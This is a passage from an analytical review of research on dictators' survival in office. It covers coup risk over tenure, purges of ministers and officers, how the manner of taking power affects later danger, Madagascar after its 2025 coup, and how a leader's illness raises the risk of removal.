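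Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimates match this for removal within the rules but not for irregular removal, where the hazard falls least for leaders with the smallest coalitions. This may be because the officers who carry out coups are often outside the winning coalition. A colonel whom the leader has never favoured has no place in it to lose, so he does not become more loyal as the leader's inner circle grows more confident.

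### Ministers with more to lose

*The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) studies cabinet ministers, who are well placed to organise a palace coup. It uses yearbooks to record 5,009 ministerial terms in 15 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004. The terms lasted about three years on average. Leaders in these countries had about a 17% chance of losing office in their first year, and the annual chance fell to about half that by year ten.

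Ministers' jobs became less secure over a similar period. The chance that the leader who appointed a minister would dismiss them typically rose by about half between the minister's first and fifth years. In some of the countries, that chance later fell.

Francois and colleagues explain this pattern by asking when a minister is able to attempt a coup and when he would want to. In their model, each year in government adds a random amount to his contacts and influence, and he can attempt a coup once the total passes a threshold. Their estimates imply that a minister who kept his job for three years would have about a 77% chance of reaching the threshold in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Mobutu Sese Seko was notorious for rotating his ministers, compared with 48% in Cameroon.

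Whether the minister wants to use this capacity depends on what he would give up. Suppose a coup has a 30% chance of success, seizing the leadership is worth 40 to him, and he gets nothing if he fails. An attempt is then worth 12 on average. Under a new leader, who may soon fall and take the whole cabinet with him, a ministerial post might be worth only 8, so the minister prefers to plot. Under a well-established leader the post might be worth 15, so he prefers to keep a fairly safe job rather than gamble it for a chance to run a new and fragile regime. Francois and colleagues call the point from which a minister prefers to stay loyal his "safe date".

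Before the safe date, the leader dismisses any minister who has the capacity for a coup, even one who is content for now. Suppose a minister would want to attempt a coup in year six. The leader would dismiss him at the start of that year, so he would do better to attempt it in year five. Foreseeing this, the leader would dismiss him at the start of year five. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first in which the minister has the capacity. Dismissals therefore become more common as ministers gain experience, then drop at the safe date. For some leaders the safe date never comes, and their ministers' risk of dismissal keeps rising.

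Other explanations of the ministers' pattern don't fit as well. If leaders were weeding out incompetent ministers, dismissals should be most common early in the ministers' tenure. But when Francois and colleagues added an extra risk of dismissal in the first year to their model, it fitted the data worse. Rotating posts so that every faction gets a turn at enriching itself could explain why the risk rises at first, but not why it later falls.

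The model is less useful for explaining why leaders themselves become safer. Francois and colleagues assume that leaders start out fragile, because of foreign intervention, shifting alliances or a weak power base, and that this fragility fades over about 15 years. Coups never happen in the model, because the leader always sees the threat and dismisses the minister in time. However, safety can reinforce itself in the model. If a leader becomes safer for any reason, his ministers can expect to keep their posts longer and have less to gain from overthrowing him.

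Greater safety can also make a coup more tempting, because it makes the leadership more valuable. When Francois and colleagues shorten the fragile period to 12 years for all leaders, including any who take power in a coup, the average ministerial term in Cameroon falls from 5.3 to 4.1 years. Ministers have more reason to plot, so the leader has to dismiss more of them.

The model's estimates of the threat are hard to believe if taken literally. The estimated chance that a coup succeeds is typically between 0.1% and 0.25%, whereas about half of real coup attempts succeed. Francois and colleagues point out that this figure is the chance of success multiplied by another unknown, the probability that the leader can demand a share of what a ministry produces. But for coups to succeed half the time, that probability would have to be 0.5% or less, which seems far too low for rulers like Mobutu.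 Their data are therefore good evidence of when leaders dismiss ministers, but weak evidence of how dangerous those ministers were.

### When the weakest leaders fall first

*An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) shows that the average hazard can fall even if no leader ever becomes safer. In its model, a dictator depends on a small group of "kingmakers", such as the owners of export firms, and keeps them loyal by spending money to raise their profits. Their export prices change randomly from year to year. When prices are low, he has to spend more to keep the kingmakers loyal. If prices fall low enough, staying in power costs more than it is worth to him, so he stops spending and the kingmakers overthrow him.

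More able dictators can provide the same benefits at a lower cost, so they survive lower prices. But a given dictator's chance of facing a price low enough to bring him down does not change with his time in office.

Suppose 100 fragile leaders with a 40% yearly risk of falling to a coup take office alongside 100 secure leaders with a 5% risk. Coups are the only way they leave office. In the first year, 40 fragile leaders and 5 secure ones fall, or 22.5% of the 200. The second year begins with 60 fragile leaders and 95 secure ones. About 29 of these 155 fall, or 18.5%.

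| Year | Fragile leaders at start | Secure leaders at start | Overthrown during year | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 60 | 95 | 29 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 36 | 90 | 19 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 13 | 81 | 9 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 63 | 4 | 5.6% |

The pooled risk more than halves in four years, though every leader who is still in office faces exactly the same risk as on his first day. If a share $\pi_i$ of new leaders have a constant yearly risk $F_i$, the pooled hazard in year $t$ is

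$$h_t = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i (1-F_i)^{t-1} F_i}{\sum_i \pi_i (1-F_i)^{t-1}}$$

and it must fall over time if the leaders' risks differ at all.

Selection of this kind could produce a curve much like the one Francois and colleagues found for African leaders. If half of new leaders had a constant yearly risk of 27% and the other half a constant risk of 7%, the average risk among those still in office would fall from 17% in the first year to about 9% in the tenth. A falling curve is therefore not enough to show that individual leaders become safer, even if it closely fits one of the theories of protection.

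Leaders can differ in their circumstances as well as their ability. Gallego and Pitchik find that coups are more likely when more kingmakers compete for the leader's position, and less likely when kingmakers risk losing their own access to power after a coup. A dataset that mixes countries with many and few kingmakers would show a coup hazard that falls with tenure for that reason alone. So would a dataset that mixes rulers with and without a working politburo or legislature.

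### Telling protection from selection

Adjusting for known differences between countries and leaders removes only part of the selection effect, because no dataset measures everything that makes a leader fragile.

Gallego and Pitchik suggest comparing leaders by the worst shock they have survived. In the example above, suppose that fragile leaders fall whenever export prices are in the lowest 40% of their usual range, while secure leaders fall only when prices are in the lowest 5%. A leader who has survived a year with prices at the 20% mark must be secure, so his risk is 5% whether he has served two years or ten. A leader who has governed only in years with prices above the 40% mark could be either type, since both survive such years, so his risk is still 22.5% regardless of his time in office.

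If selection were the whole explanation, tenure would not predict coup risk among leaders whose worst shocks had been equally bad. If long-serving leaders in that group were still safer than new ones, that would be evidence that time in office protects leaders.

Gallego and Pitchik propose this test but do not carry it out. It would need a shock that often leads to coups and that the leader cannot influence. Copper prices might work for Zambia, which depends heavily on copper exports, but it would be hard to find one measure that worked for many countries. Surviving a crisis may also change the leader's position. For example, he might use the crisis as an excuse to arrest his rivals. The test would then wrongly count some real protection as selection.

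Another approach would be to study leaders whom outsiders shielded from coups during their first years. Suppose that foreign troops completely protected all 200 leaders in the example for two years and then left. If selection alone explained why risk falls with tenure, the leaders' risk would jump to 22.5% when the troops left, because none of the fragile ones would have fallen yet. If time in office also protected leaders, their risk would be lower than that. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to help a new leader through the first two years, since under pure selection the help would only postpone the danger. Foreign powers have protected some African rulers, including Mobutu, but they choose whom to protect and for how long, so a simple comparison with unprotected rulers would be misleading.

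Leaders who return to office could also provide evidence. A leader who is safe because of who he is should be about as safe at the start of his second period in power as at the end of his first, but one who was safe because of the position he had built up should be vulnerable again. However, few leaders come back, and the country may have changed a lot by the time they do.

The most direct evidence so far concerns leaders' power rather than their risk of being overthrown. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators often increase their personal power greatly and quite quickly after surviving a coup attempt. They argue that a failed coup gives the leader both a strong motive and an opportunity to take power from the ruling coalition. This supports Svolik's claim that a leader's position can change while he is in office, though it suggests that power often shifts suddenly after open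 conflict as well as through small, hidden steps.

It is unclear how much safer dictators become when they take more power after surviving a coup attempt. The survivors may have been stronger than average to begin with, and taking more power may provoke further plots. To measure this, a researcher would have to follow the same leaders and test whether coups became less likely after their personal power increased.

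Selection must explain some of the fall in average risk, because leaders and countries clearly differ in how vulnerable they are to coups. Some leaders, such as Stalin, also became much harder to remove over time. But nobody has shown how much of the fall comes from leaders becoming harder to remove, and it could be a small part.

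## Does the way a leader took power change the early danger?

Some leaders may be harder to overthrow than others from the start, and the way they took power is one of the few clues insiders have. A rebel commander who has just defeated the national army has shown that many people will fight for him. When a vice-president takes over because the president has died, rivals can only guess how many officers would defend him.

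### Force as proof of support

Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, tested whether the way leaders take power affects how they lose it. They studied 773 leaders who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016 and held power for at least a week.

| Type of entry | What it includes | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Succession, selection or election with the outgoing regime's consent | 431 |
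| Irregular reorganisation | Reshuffling coups (95) and leaders whom the regime chose during a crisis (88) | 183 |
| Irregular replacement | Regime-changing coups (108), rebellions (27) and protest movements (4) | 139 |
| Foreign installation | Another country's forces put the leader in power | 20 |

Of these leaders, 386 left voluntarily or because of ill health, and 53 died of natural causes in office. Reshuffling coups removed 83 and regime-changing coups 66. Protests brought down 31, rebellions 28 and foreign powers 24. Assassins killed 19, and colleagues forced out 19 by legal means such as impeachment.

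In a dictatorship, nobody knows how much support the leader has. Elections are rigged or absent, and people who dislike him have good reason to hide it. Weak and strong leaders alike hold parades and boast of their popularity, so rivals learn very little from these displays. It is much harder for a weak leader to overthrow a whole regime, because his supporters have to take serious risks and win. Rivals of a leader who has done so can infer that they would probably lose a direct fight. A leader who took power in a reshuffle has shown only that he won a contest within a divided ruling group, and signs of that division may even encourage outsiders to attack.

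Sudduth and Bell estimate that leaders who replaced a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be overthrown by regime-changing coups, rebellions or protests than leaders who rose through an irregular reorganisation. Their coefficients imply that the gap is largest in year one, when a leader from a reorganisation faces about 13 times the risk of such an overthrow (95% confidence interval about 5 to 37). The ratio drops to about four by year five and two by year ten, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after about eight years.

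The gap closes mainly because the risk of overthrow rises for the initially protected leaders, roughly quadrupling between year one and year ten. Over the same period, the risk for leaders from reorganisations falls by a little over a quarter. Sudduth and Bell argue that this happens because old evidence of support becomes less informative, partly because leaders change their allies. Omar al-Bashir, for example, took power in Sudan with the backing of Islamists, including Hassan al-Turabi, but later broke with them and jailed al-Turabi.

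Replacing a regime does not protect a leader against his own allies. Plotters inside the ruling coalition can split it and take part of it with them, so they do not have to defeat it. An assassin can also avoid fighting the coalition. Laurent Kabila was assassinated in the Democratic Republic of Congo even though his coalition was strong enough for his son to succeed him. Sudduth and Bell find no clear early reduction in removals by insiders or assassins.

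The way leaders take power seems to affect how they lose it more than how soon they lose it. About 60% of leaders who came to power through a coup, civil war or protest were still in power three years later, which was not significantly different from the share among leaders who came to power by regular means.

Some of the contrast with leaders from reorganisations probably arises because many of them took over during crises. In their first year, leaders whom the regime chose during a crisis faced about four times the risk of overthrow of leaders with a regular entry, while leaders from reshuffling coups faced about the same risk as those with a regular entry. When Liberia's president Charles Taylor gave up power in 2003 during a civil war, his vice-president, Moses Blah, succeeded him. A leader who takes over in such a crisis is in danger regardless of how much personal support rivals think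 he has.

It is also hard to tell why leaders who replace a regime are safer. The reason may be their strength itself, what rivals have learned about it, or their removal of the old regime's officers. Any of these would produce a low risk that rises as the coalition changes.

### Which coups become rarer with time?

Most studies of tenure combine reshuffling and regime-changing coups, but Sudduth and Bell also estimate them separately for the same leaders. Holding the leader's age constant, the odds of a reshuffling coup are about 62% lower in year ten than in year one (95% confidence interval: 36% to 77%). Allowing for nine years of ageing reduces the fall to about 55%.

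There is no such evidence for regime-changing coups. Their odds rise by an estimated 84% or so over the same period, but the confidence interval is very wide, from a fall of about a quarter to a more than fourfold increase. The early danger that other studies find may therefore come mostly from colleagues who want a different leader rather than from people who want a different regime.

The type of coup that brought a leader to power also matters. Compared with leaders who did not enter by coup, those who led regime-changing coups had about 83% lower odds of falling to another one and about the same odds of falling to a reshuffling coup. Leaders who entered through a reshuffling coup had more than twice the odds of falling to another, but this extra risk became clear only after their first two years.

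Political scientists call the tendency of one coup to lead to another the "coup trap". Sudduth and Bell conclude that it consists mainly of successive reshuffling coups. When a junta replaces its chairman by force, its members learn that this can be done, and most of them remain in a position to do it again.

Whether a country has a ruling party influences these risks more than how its leader took power. Other things being equal, dictators in countries with a ruling party had about 94% lower odds of falling to a regime-changing coup and 55% lower odds of falling to a reshuffling coup.

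### When can a leader afford a purge?

A leader who fears his allies may want to purge them by dismissing, demoting or eliminating those who could threaten him. But they may see the purge coming and attempt a coup first.

In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours of the announcement the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Neither leader was new to office, as Obote had led Uganda since 1962 and Sharif had been back in power since 1997.

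Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks when a leader can purge officers without provoking a coup, even if they can see exactly what he is doing. In her two-period model, the leader decides in the first period how severely to purge. The officers then attempt a coup at once or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect in the second period, when the leader offers them a share of the country's resources and they accept it or attempt a coup.

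The officers' chance of a successful coup is $p_1$ now and would be $p_2$ later without a purge. A purge of severity $c$ reduces the later chance to $p_2/(1+c)$. They will tolerate the purge as long as their later chance is at least as good as their present one, so the most severe purge the leader can safely carry out is

$$c^* = \frac{p_2}{p_1} - 1$$

Suppose a coup by the officers has a 20% chance of success now but would have a 50% chance later. The country's resources are worth 100, but the fighting destroys some of them, so a successful coup is worth 80 to the officers. A failed coup gives them nothing. The purge lowers the leader's payoff by 10.

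Without a purge, a coup in the second period would be worth 40 to the officers on average (50% of 80), so the leader would have to give them 40 to keep them loyal. With a purge that cuts their later chance to 20%, a coup is worth 16 in either period, so they gain nothing by acting now and the leader has to give them only 16 later. He saves 24 at a cost of 10. If he cut their later chance to 10%, waiting would be worth only 8, and they would attempt a coup immediately.

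If the officers' present chance of success is instead 40%, the leader can safely reduce their later chance only from 50% to 40%, which saves him 8, less than the cost. If their present chance is 60%, they attempt a coup immediately even without a purge, because they expect to be weaker later. In the model, a leader therefore purges when a coup is unusually unlikely to succeed, which makes the officers' temporary weakness last.

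The model assumes that both sides know these chances, so the leader never purges too severely by mistake. Obote and Sharif may have misjudged how many officers would obey them, or their commanders may have been about to move against them anyway. Pakistan's case does support another of the model's assumptions, that a purge takes time to work, because Musharraf's supporters still held their posts after he had lost his.

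### Do leaders purge because they are in danger?

Sudduth argues that a successful coup temporarily weakens the officers who might attempt the next one. The coup shows that the new leader has enough armed support to bring down a government, so undecided officers will expect others to stay loyal and hesitate to join a plot. After Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in a 1969 coup, he dismissed three officers from the group that had helped him. One of them organised a coup against him, but it failed after other officers refused to join. As time passes, the original coup becomes weaker evidence of whom officers support now, and plotting becomes easier again.

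She tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, using news reports to record when each leader purged military officers or the ministers in charge of the security forces. She left out dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had fought against the new leader during his coup. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%.

Leaders who had taken power in a coup had about 68% lower odds than other leaders of being ousted in a coup during their first year. This difference was statistically significant only for about the first three years. After that, their estimated risk kept rising and overtook that of other leaders in about year six. These leaders therefore do not follow the general pattern in which danger is greatest at the start.

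They also had about three times the odds of purging in their first year, and this difference remained significant for about six years. Other leaders were least likely to purge immediately after taking office, when their risk of a coup was highest.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the view that danger causes purges. Philip Roessler, who studies coups and civil wars in Africa, argues that new leaders exclude rival groups because the threat of a coup is high when they take over. As Sudduth describes his argument, seizing power by force increases the threat by creating more enemies. If danger were the main reason for purges, leaders who had not come to power in a coup should purge most in their first year, but Sudduth finds the opposite.

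Sudduth's low estimate of early coup risk is weaker evidence against Roessler because it is based only on successful coups. A leader may face many enemies who try and fail to remove him, or who would have succeeded if he had not purged them first. Sudduth checks the second possibility by adding purges to her model of coup risk, and coup leaders still have an early advantage. But a variable for whether a purge took place cannot show what would have happened without it. Data on attempts would be more useful, because frequent failed attempts against new coup leaders would support Roessler's account and few attempts would support Sudduth's.

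In another test, Sudduth compares each leader's estimated coup risk with the median for his country. A risk one percentage point below the median went with about 11% higher odds of a purge. She estimates the risk partly from whether the leader took power in a coup and how long he has served, so the test may largely repeat her finding that new coup leaders purge more.

Sudduth's theory is also in some tension with her work with Bell. Most of the purges in her data did not target people tied to the previous government, so the theory works only if the leader's own officers were temporarily weak. But she and Bell found that leading a regime-changing coup did not clearly protect leaders from removal by allies, and that leaders who entered through reshuffling coups later faced more danger from their allies.

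The early safety in her pooled results may come mostly from leaders who replaced a whole regime and so had less to fear from outsiders. It may not extend to a general who has just deposed another general from the same junta and wants to purge its other members. To test this, a researcher would need to estimate separately how often purges by each type of coup leader provoke a coup attempt.

### What happens after a coup fails?

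A leader may get another chance to purge if a coup against him fails. Sudduth, writing as Jun Koga, argued this in her 2013 dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. In her later data, leaders who had survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of purging in a given year.

Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, measured how surviving a coup attempt affects leaders' personal power more broadly. They used data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, including 139 failed coups. Their measure of personal power runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight indicators, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether he chooses the ruling party's executive committee. It rose by an average of 0.06 in years when a leader survived a coup attempt and 0.009 in years without an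 attempt.

The increase also appears in a comparison of the three years before a failed coup with the three years after it, where it is between about 0.07 and 0.14, depending on the model. Over leaders' whole time in office, the increase is only about 0.04 to 0.06 after adjustment for other influences, and it is not clearly different from zero. Failed coups may therefore mainly bring forward an increase that would have happened anyway.

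A failed coup exposes some of the leader's opponents. Timoneda and colleagues argue that it also changes the calculations of insiders who took no part, since they might have lost their positions if the plotters had won. These insiders may accept a more powerful leader if he protects them from rival factions. But a failed coup does not always show that the leader is strong, because many coups fail through poor planning or bad luck.

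In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 and at first ruled with a council of 12 officers. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and his power seemed to be fading. After council members and other officers attempted a coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members and abolished it two years later. He also began putting members of his tribe in sensitive security posts. An air force unit still tried to overthrow him in 1980, and another coup attempt failed in 1993.

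Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argue that failed coups can instead push leaders towards democratic reform, because survivors may share power to reduce the discontent behind the coup. Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power would make it easier for insiders to organise the next one. Failed coups can lead to reform in some countries and to greater personal power for the leader in others, but personal power increases on average, which suggests that reform is less common.

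If failed coups do give leaders a chance to remove their rivals, time in office only partly shows how secure a leader is. Gaddafi's best chance came in his sixth year, but a leader who takes power in a regime-changing coup may get his best chance in his first year.

### Madagascar since the 2025 coup

Colonel Michaël Randrianirina became Madagascar's leader on 17 October 2025, after his troops switched sides. On 18 October 2026 he accused close associates in high office of preparing a coup but gave no names or details, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Earlier in his rule, he had blamed supporters of Andry Rajoelina, the president he replaced.

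Mandimbisoa R. (2026) reports in *Conjoncture : Michaël Randrianirina soupçonne des proches du pouvoir de vouloir le renverser* that Colonel Randrianirina accused people around him of using occult practices to end his rule. He linked this threat to recent fires, road accidents and illnesses among his guards. The accusation is weak evidence of a real plot, since he offered nothing to support it.

Five weeks later, on the night of 23–24 November, the National Assembly removed its speaker, Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko, one of the regime's most powerful figures. The vote was 112 to 37, three votes more than the two-thirds majority required. The political group that led the effort supports the colonel. The official reason was unspecified serious misconduct, but allAfrica cites Malagasy press reports that the speaker and the colonel had fallen out, partly over whether the speaker would run for president.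 By 1 December, Randrianasoloniaiko was challenging his removal before the constitutional court.

The speaker had helped the colonel take power, including by petitioning the same court to give the new government a legal basis. Paingotra (2026), in *Siteny tombe du perchoir*, suggests the colonel is now secure enough not to need him, but leaves open whether the vote was arranged by the presidency to remove a rival, by deputies still loyal to Rajoelina, or by both.

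If the colonel did arrange it, this would resemble the early purges that Sudduth describes, in which new leaders turn on the people who helped them. But the speaker was a civilian who commanded no troops, so his removal would not count as a purge in her data. He was also much less able than Amin or Musharraf to respond with a coup.

The 2025 takeover is hard to classify as either a reshuffling or a regime-changing coup. It drove President Rajoelina into exile, and the new government plans a referendum on a new constitution in 2027. But the National Assembly and the constitutional court survived. Many of the deputies who now support the colonel had backed Rajoelina until days before he fell, so their support is poor evidence of a loyal coalition. Even if the takeover was a regime-changing coup, Sudduth and Bell's results suggest that this would offer the colonel little protection against his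 own allies.

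## What happens when a leader falls ill or dies in office?

When a leader falls ill, even one who has survived the dangerous early years and removed his rivals, insiders may doubt how long he can keep rewarding them, and some may look for a replacement. Illness seems to make leaders more likely to lose office, although the evidence is weaker for coups than for removal within the rules. If a leader dies in office, several people may want his job, but coups soon after a ruler's natural death are uncommon.

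### Why supporters desert a dying leader

In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they are surer of their places under the present leader than under a challenger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017), in *Political Succession*, extend the theory to cover shocks to a leader's health. Let $h$ be the chance that the leader lives to the next period. An established leader who lives will keep his supporters. If he dies, each supporter's chance of a place under his successor is $W/S$, the size of the winning coalition divided by that of the selectorate. A loyal supporter's chance of keeping her place is therefore

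$$h + (1-h)\frac{W}{S}$$

Under a challenger her chance would be $W/S$, so the leader's advantage is

$$h + (1-h)\frac{W}{S} - \frac{W}{S} = h\left(1 - \frac{W}{S}\right)$$

If $W/S$ is 0.2, a healthy leader has an advantage of 0.8. A leader with an even chance of living has an advantage of 0.4, and one who is certain to die has none. If a lasting place is worth 100 to each supporter, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.4 must pay each of them 40 more to match the same offer from a challenger.

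Illness can therefore undo the protection that comes with time in office. The established leader with an even chance of living has an advantage of 0.4, even if he has spent 20 years choosing people he trusts. A healthy newcomer whose supporters are only 60% sure of their places has the same advantage.

Supporters can help bring a leader down without organising a coup, by declining to defend the leader against somebody else. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore conclude that a higher risk of removal by one route also raises the risk by others. They give the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos as examples. Both were chronically ill when crowds drove them out, and much of the Shah's army stood aside.

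These examples are weak evidence because both leaders lost power. Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria had a stroke in 2013 and rarely spoke in public again, but he stayed in office six more years. The army pushed him out in April 2019, after weeks of mass protests against his plan to seek a fifth term. His supporters had known about his condition for years, so illness alone cannot explain why they abandoned him when they did.

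One reason the leader's supporters might have waited is that they expected his successor to keep them in the coalition, which would give them much less to fear from the leader's death. In the model, a successor chooses his coalition afresh.

### Keeping the illness secret

A leader who hides his illness can avoid losing support. An article from the Hoover Institution describes how the Shah smuggled French doctors into Iran and visited clinics under false names to hide his cancer. Leaders often prefer foreign hospitals because doctors at home may talk. Secrecy can shorten their lives. One of the Shah's cancer specialists hinted that he might have survived if the same doctors had treated him as an ordinary patient from the start.

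A leader who goes abroad for treatment also gives plotters an opportunity, because he is not there to rally his troops. Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and was still recovering in Morocco on 7 January 2019, when a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station. They said his recent New Year's address had increased doubts about his ability to govern. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours. A lieutenant led the plotters, and no senior commander joined him despite Bongo's illness and absence.

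When secrecy fails, a leader can try to buy loyalty or remove the people he suspects. He can also bring more people into his coalition, as a chronically ill leader should under Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory. This makes the regime more accountable, but most of the disadvantages fall on his successor. The Hoover Institution article, however, reports finding no leader who had used his approaching death as an opportunity to leave his country a democracy.

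Secrecy is also a problem for researchers, because insiders act on what they believe about a leader's health, while researchers usually know only the date and cause of his death. Supporters may not react to a cancer that the leader hides well, and a false rumour of illness could set off a plot against a healthy leader.

### Do ill leaders lose office more often?

For their 2018 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used software and human coders to find the cause of death in the obituaries of 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it. They classified 446 deaths as chronic, meaning that they followed a serious long-term illness, such as cancer, that would have been hard to hide from close advisers. They classified another 122 as acute, such as deaths from sudden infections. Obituaries that gave only "heart attack" or "natural causes" were difficult to classify, because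 either could follow years of visible illness or come without warning.

They then measured how close each leader was to a natural death in a given year:

$$\text{closeness to death} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{years until death}}$$

This measure equals 1 in the year of death, 1/2 in the year before, and 0 for leaders who had more than five years to live. Each figure below is the risk of removal in the year of death divided by the risk for a leader who was not close to death.

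| Type of removal | Death from chronic illness | Other natural death |
|---|---|---|
| All domestic removals | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Regular removals | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Irregular removals | 2.8 | 2.7 |

A leader in the last year of a chronic illness faced nearly four times the usual risk of losing office to domestic opponents. In the year before that, the risk was about double. The fourfold estimate may be slightly too high, since we expect the combined estimate to lie between the separate estimates for regular and irregular removals. The model used for the fourfold estimate includes 29 extra removals and fits the same pattern over time to every kind of exit.

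The effect on regular removals is hard to interpret because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count retirements among them. A president who resigns to have chemotherapy appears in the data as a regular removal, just like one whose party votes him out. Such resignations would produce the pattern in the table, in which chronic illness greatly increases regular exits and other natural deaths do not. Some of the removals that look like disloyalty may therefore be resignations by leaders who decided they were too ill to continue.

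Resignations are less of a problem for the estimate for irregular removals, but that estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 14% reduction in risk to a nearly ninefold increase, so it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report a highly significant effect when they exclude leaders who had passed the normal life expectancy.

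The similar estimates for chronic illness and other natural deaths are a more serious problem for the theory. If supporters deserted a leader because they could see that he was dying, chronic illness should raise the risk of removal much more than a sudden infection nobody could foresee. The two estimates are almost equal for irregular removals. The gap for all removals also narrows in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's appendix, where a broader measure of ill health includes older leaders who died of heart attacks, strokes or unspecified natural causes. The risk is then 3.4 times as high for leaders in ill health and 2.8 times as high for others close to death.

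One possible reason is that losing power harms a ruler's health. A deposed ruler may go to prison, lose his doctors or drink himself to death in exile. He would then appear in the data as close to death when he lost power, even though he had been healthy at the time. This could happen with either kind of illness.

Leaders who were killed introduce the opposite error. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cannot know when these leaders would have died naturally, so they assume that none was near death. If officers overthrow and execute a president with advanced cancer, the data record him as a healthy leader who fell to a coup. In the narrowest autocracies 15% of leaders were killed, compared with 2% in the broadest democracies, so the error is most likely to hide an effect of illness where coups are most common.

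It is also unclear whether illness matters more in autocracies, as the theory predicts. Chronic illness multiplied the risk of removal by about 4.1 for leaders with the smallest coalitions and 3.3 for those with the largest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Does illness lead to bad government?

Ill leaders might lose office simply because illness makes them govern badly. A ruler in constant pain may miss meetings, misjudge a crisis or leave decisions to incompetent favourites. His supporters could then want him gone even if they weren't worried about their own places under his successor. This explanation is plausible because individual rulers affect how well a country does. Jones and Olken (2004) used deaths in office to compare economic growth under successive leaders and found that leaders affected growth, particularly in autocracies.

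Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the explanation by looking at growth when leaders were ill. Growth should fall as leaders approach death if illness makes them less competent, but it might rise if they spend more to keep their supporters. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died from chronic illness. Other natural deaths had no clear effect.

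This is evidence against a general economic decline under ill leaders, but it does not establish that those leaders were buying loyalty. Ill leaders with weak economies may have lost office before their final year, leaving mostly those with stronger economies in the data. Growth is also a poor measure of the abilities that matter most for surviving a coup. An ill ruler may leave the economy to a capable finance minister but fail to notice that his generals have stopped reporting to him.

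### Illness and coup attempts

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimate the effect of a leader's illness on coups alone. They use Powell and Thyne's data for 162 countries, including failed attempts. They count a leader as ill if he died of a chronic disease within the following five years. They compare years within the same country and allow the effect of illness to vary with the size of the winning coalition, measured on a new scale from 0 to 1.

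The estimated change in the chance of a coup in a given year is

$$-0.094 + 0.611W - 0.602W^2$$

where $W$ is now a position on this scale. Illness goes with an increase of about six percentage points in the middle of the scale, and two to three points a quarter of the way from either end. Since coup attempts occur in only about 4% of country-years overall, six points is a large increase.

The formula implies that illness makes coups less likely at both ends of the scale. At the bottom, the estimated reduction is more than nine percentage points, which is hard to believe because few countries have a yearly risk that high. The reduction probably comes from the shape of the formula, since a curve of this kind that rises in the middle has to fall on both sides, whether or not the real risk does.

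The result still doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which leaders with the smallest coalitions lose the most loyalty when they fall ill. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue separately that systems with mid-sized coalitions should be unstable. Supporters in these systems get the least out of the existing arrangement and could gain if the coalition became either smaller or larger, so they have less reason to defend it.

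The model explains only about 3% of the variation in coups within countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected a weak fit, because a leader who sees a coup coming will try to prevent it. They find some evidence that leaders do this. A ten-percentage-point increase in estimated coup risk was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in coalition size over three years, which they interpret as leaders purging their supporters.

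That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because many coups against ill leaders would support it and few could be attributed to the leaders' precautions. Evidence on what insiders knew and how the leader responded would be more convincing than another model of when coups occurred.

### Who would rather wait?

A coup against a dying leader may also be unnecessary. Suppose a general thinks a coup has a 50% chance of success. Taking power would be worth 100 to him and failure -60, so an attempt is worth 20 on average. If he thinks he has a 40% chance of taking over peacefully when the leader dies, waiting is worth 40. If he expects the next leader to dismiss him, waiting is worth nothing, and he should act while the current leader is still alive.

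A leader's illness can therefore make insiders who expect to gain from the succession more willing to wait, while making those who expect to lose from it more likely to attempt a coup, especially if they command troops.

*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* finds that older leaders face a higher risk of irregular removal. *Alternation through Death* (2018), which covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, finds that violent rebellion is less likely under older dictators. It argues that opponents of an old ruler can wait for him to die, much as an opposition party in a democracy can wait for the next election. The papers may differ because rebels are mostly outside the government and lose little by waiting, while a minister or general may lose everything when the ruler dies. The finding about rebellion may therefore not apply to coups.

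Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali became prime minister of Tunisia in October 1987 under President Habib Bourguiba, who was 84 and had led the country for three decades. The constitution made the prime minister next in line if the president died or became incapable of governing. But Bourguiba had dismissed two prime ministers in the previous 16 months, so Ben Ali could easily have lost his place if he had waited for the president to die. On 7 November he had seven doctors declare Bourguiba unfit for office, then took over as president.

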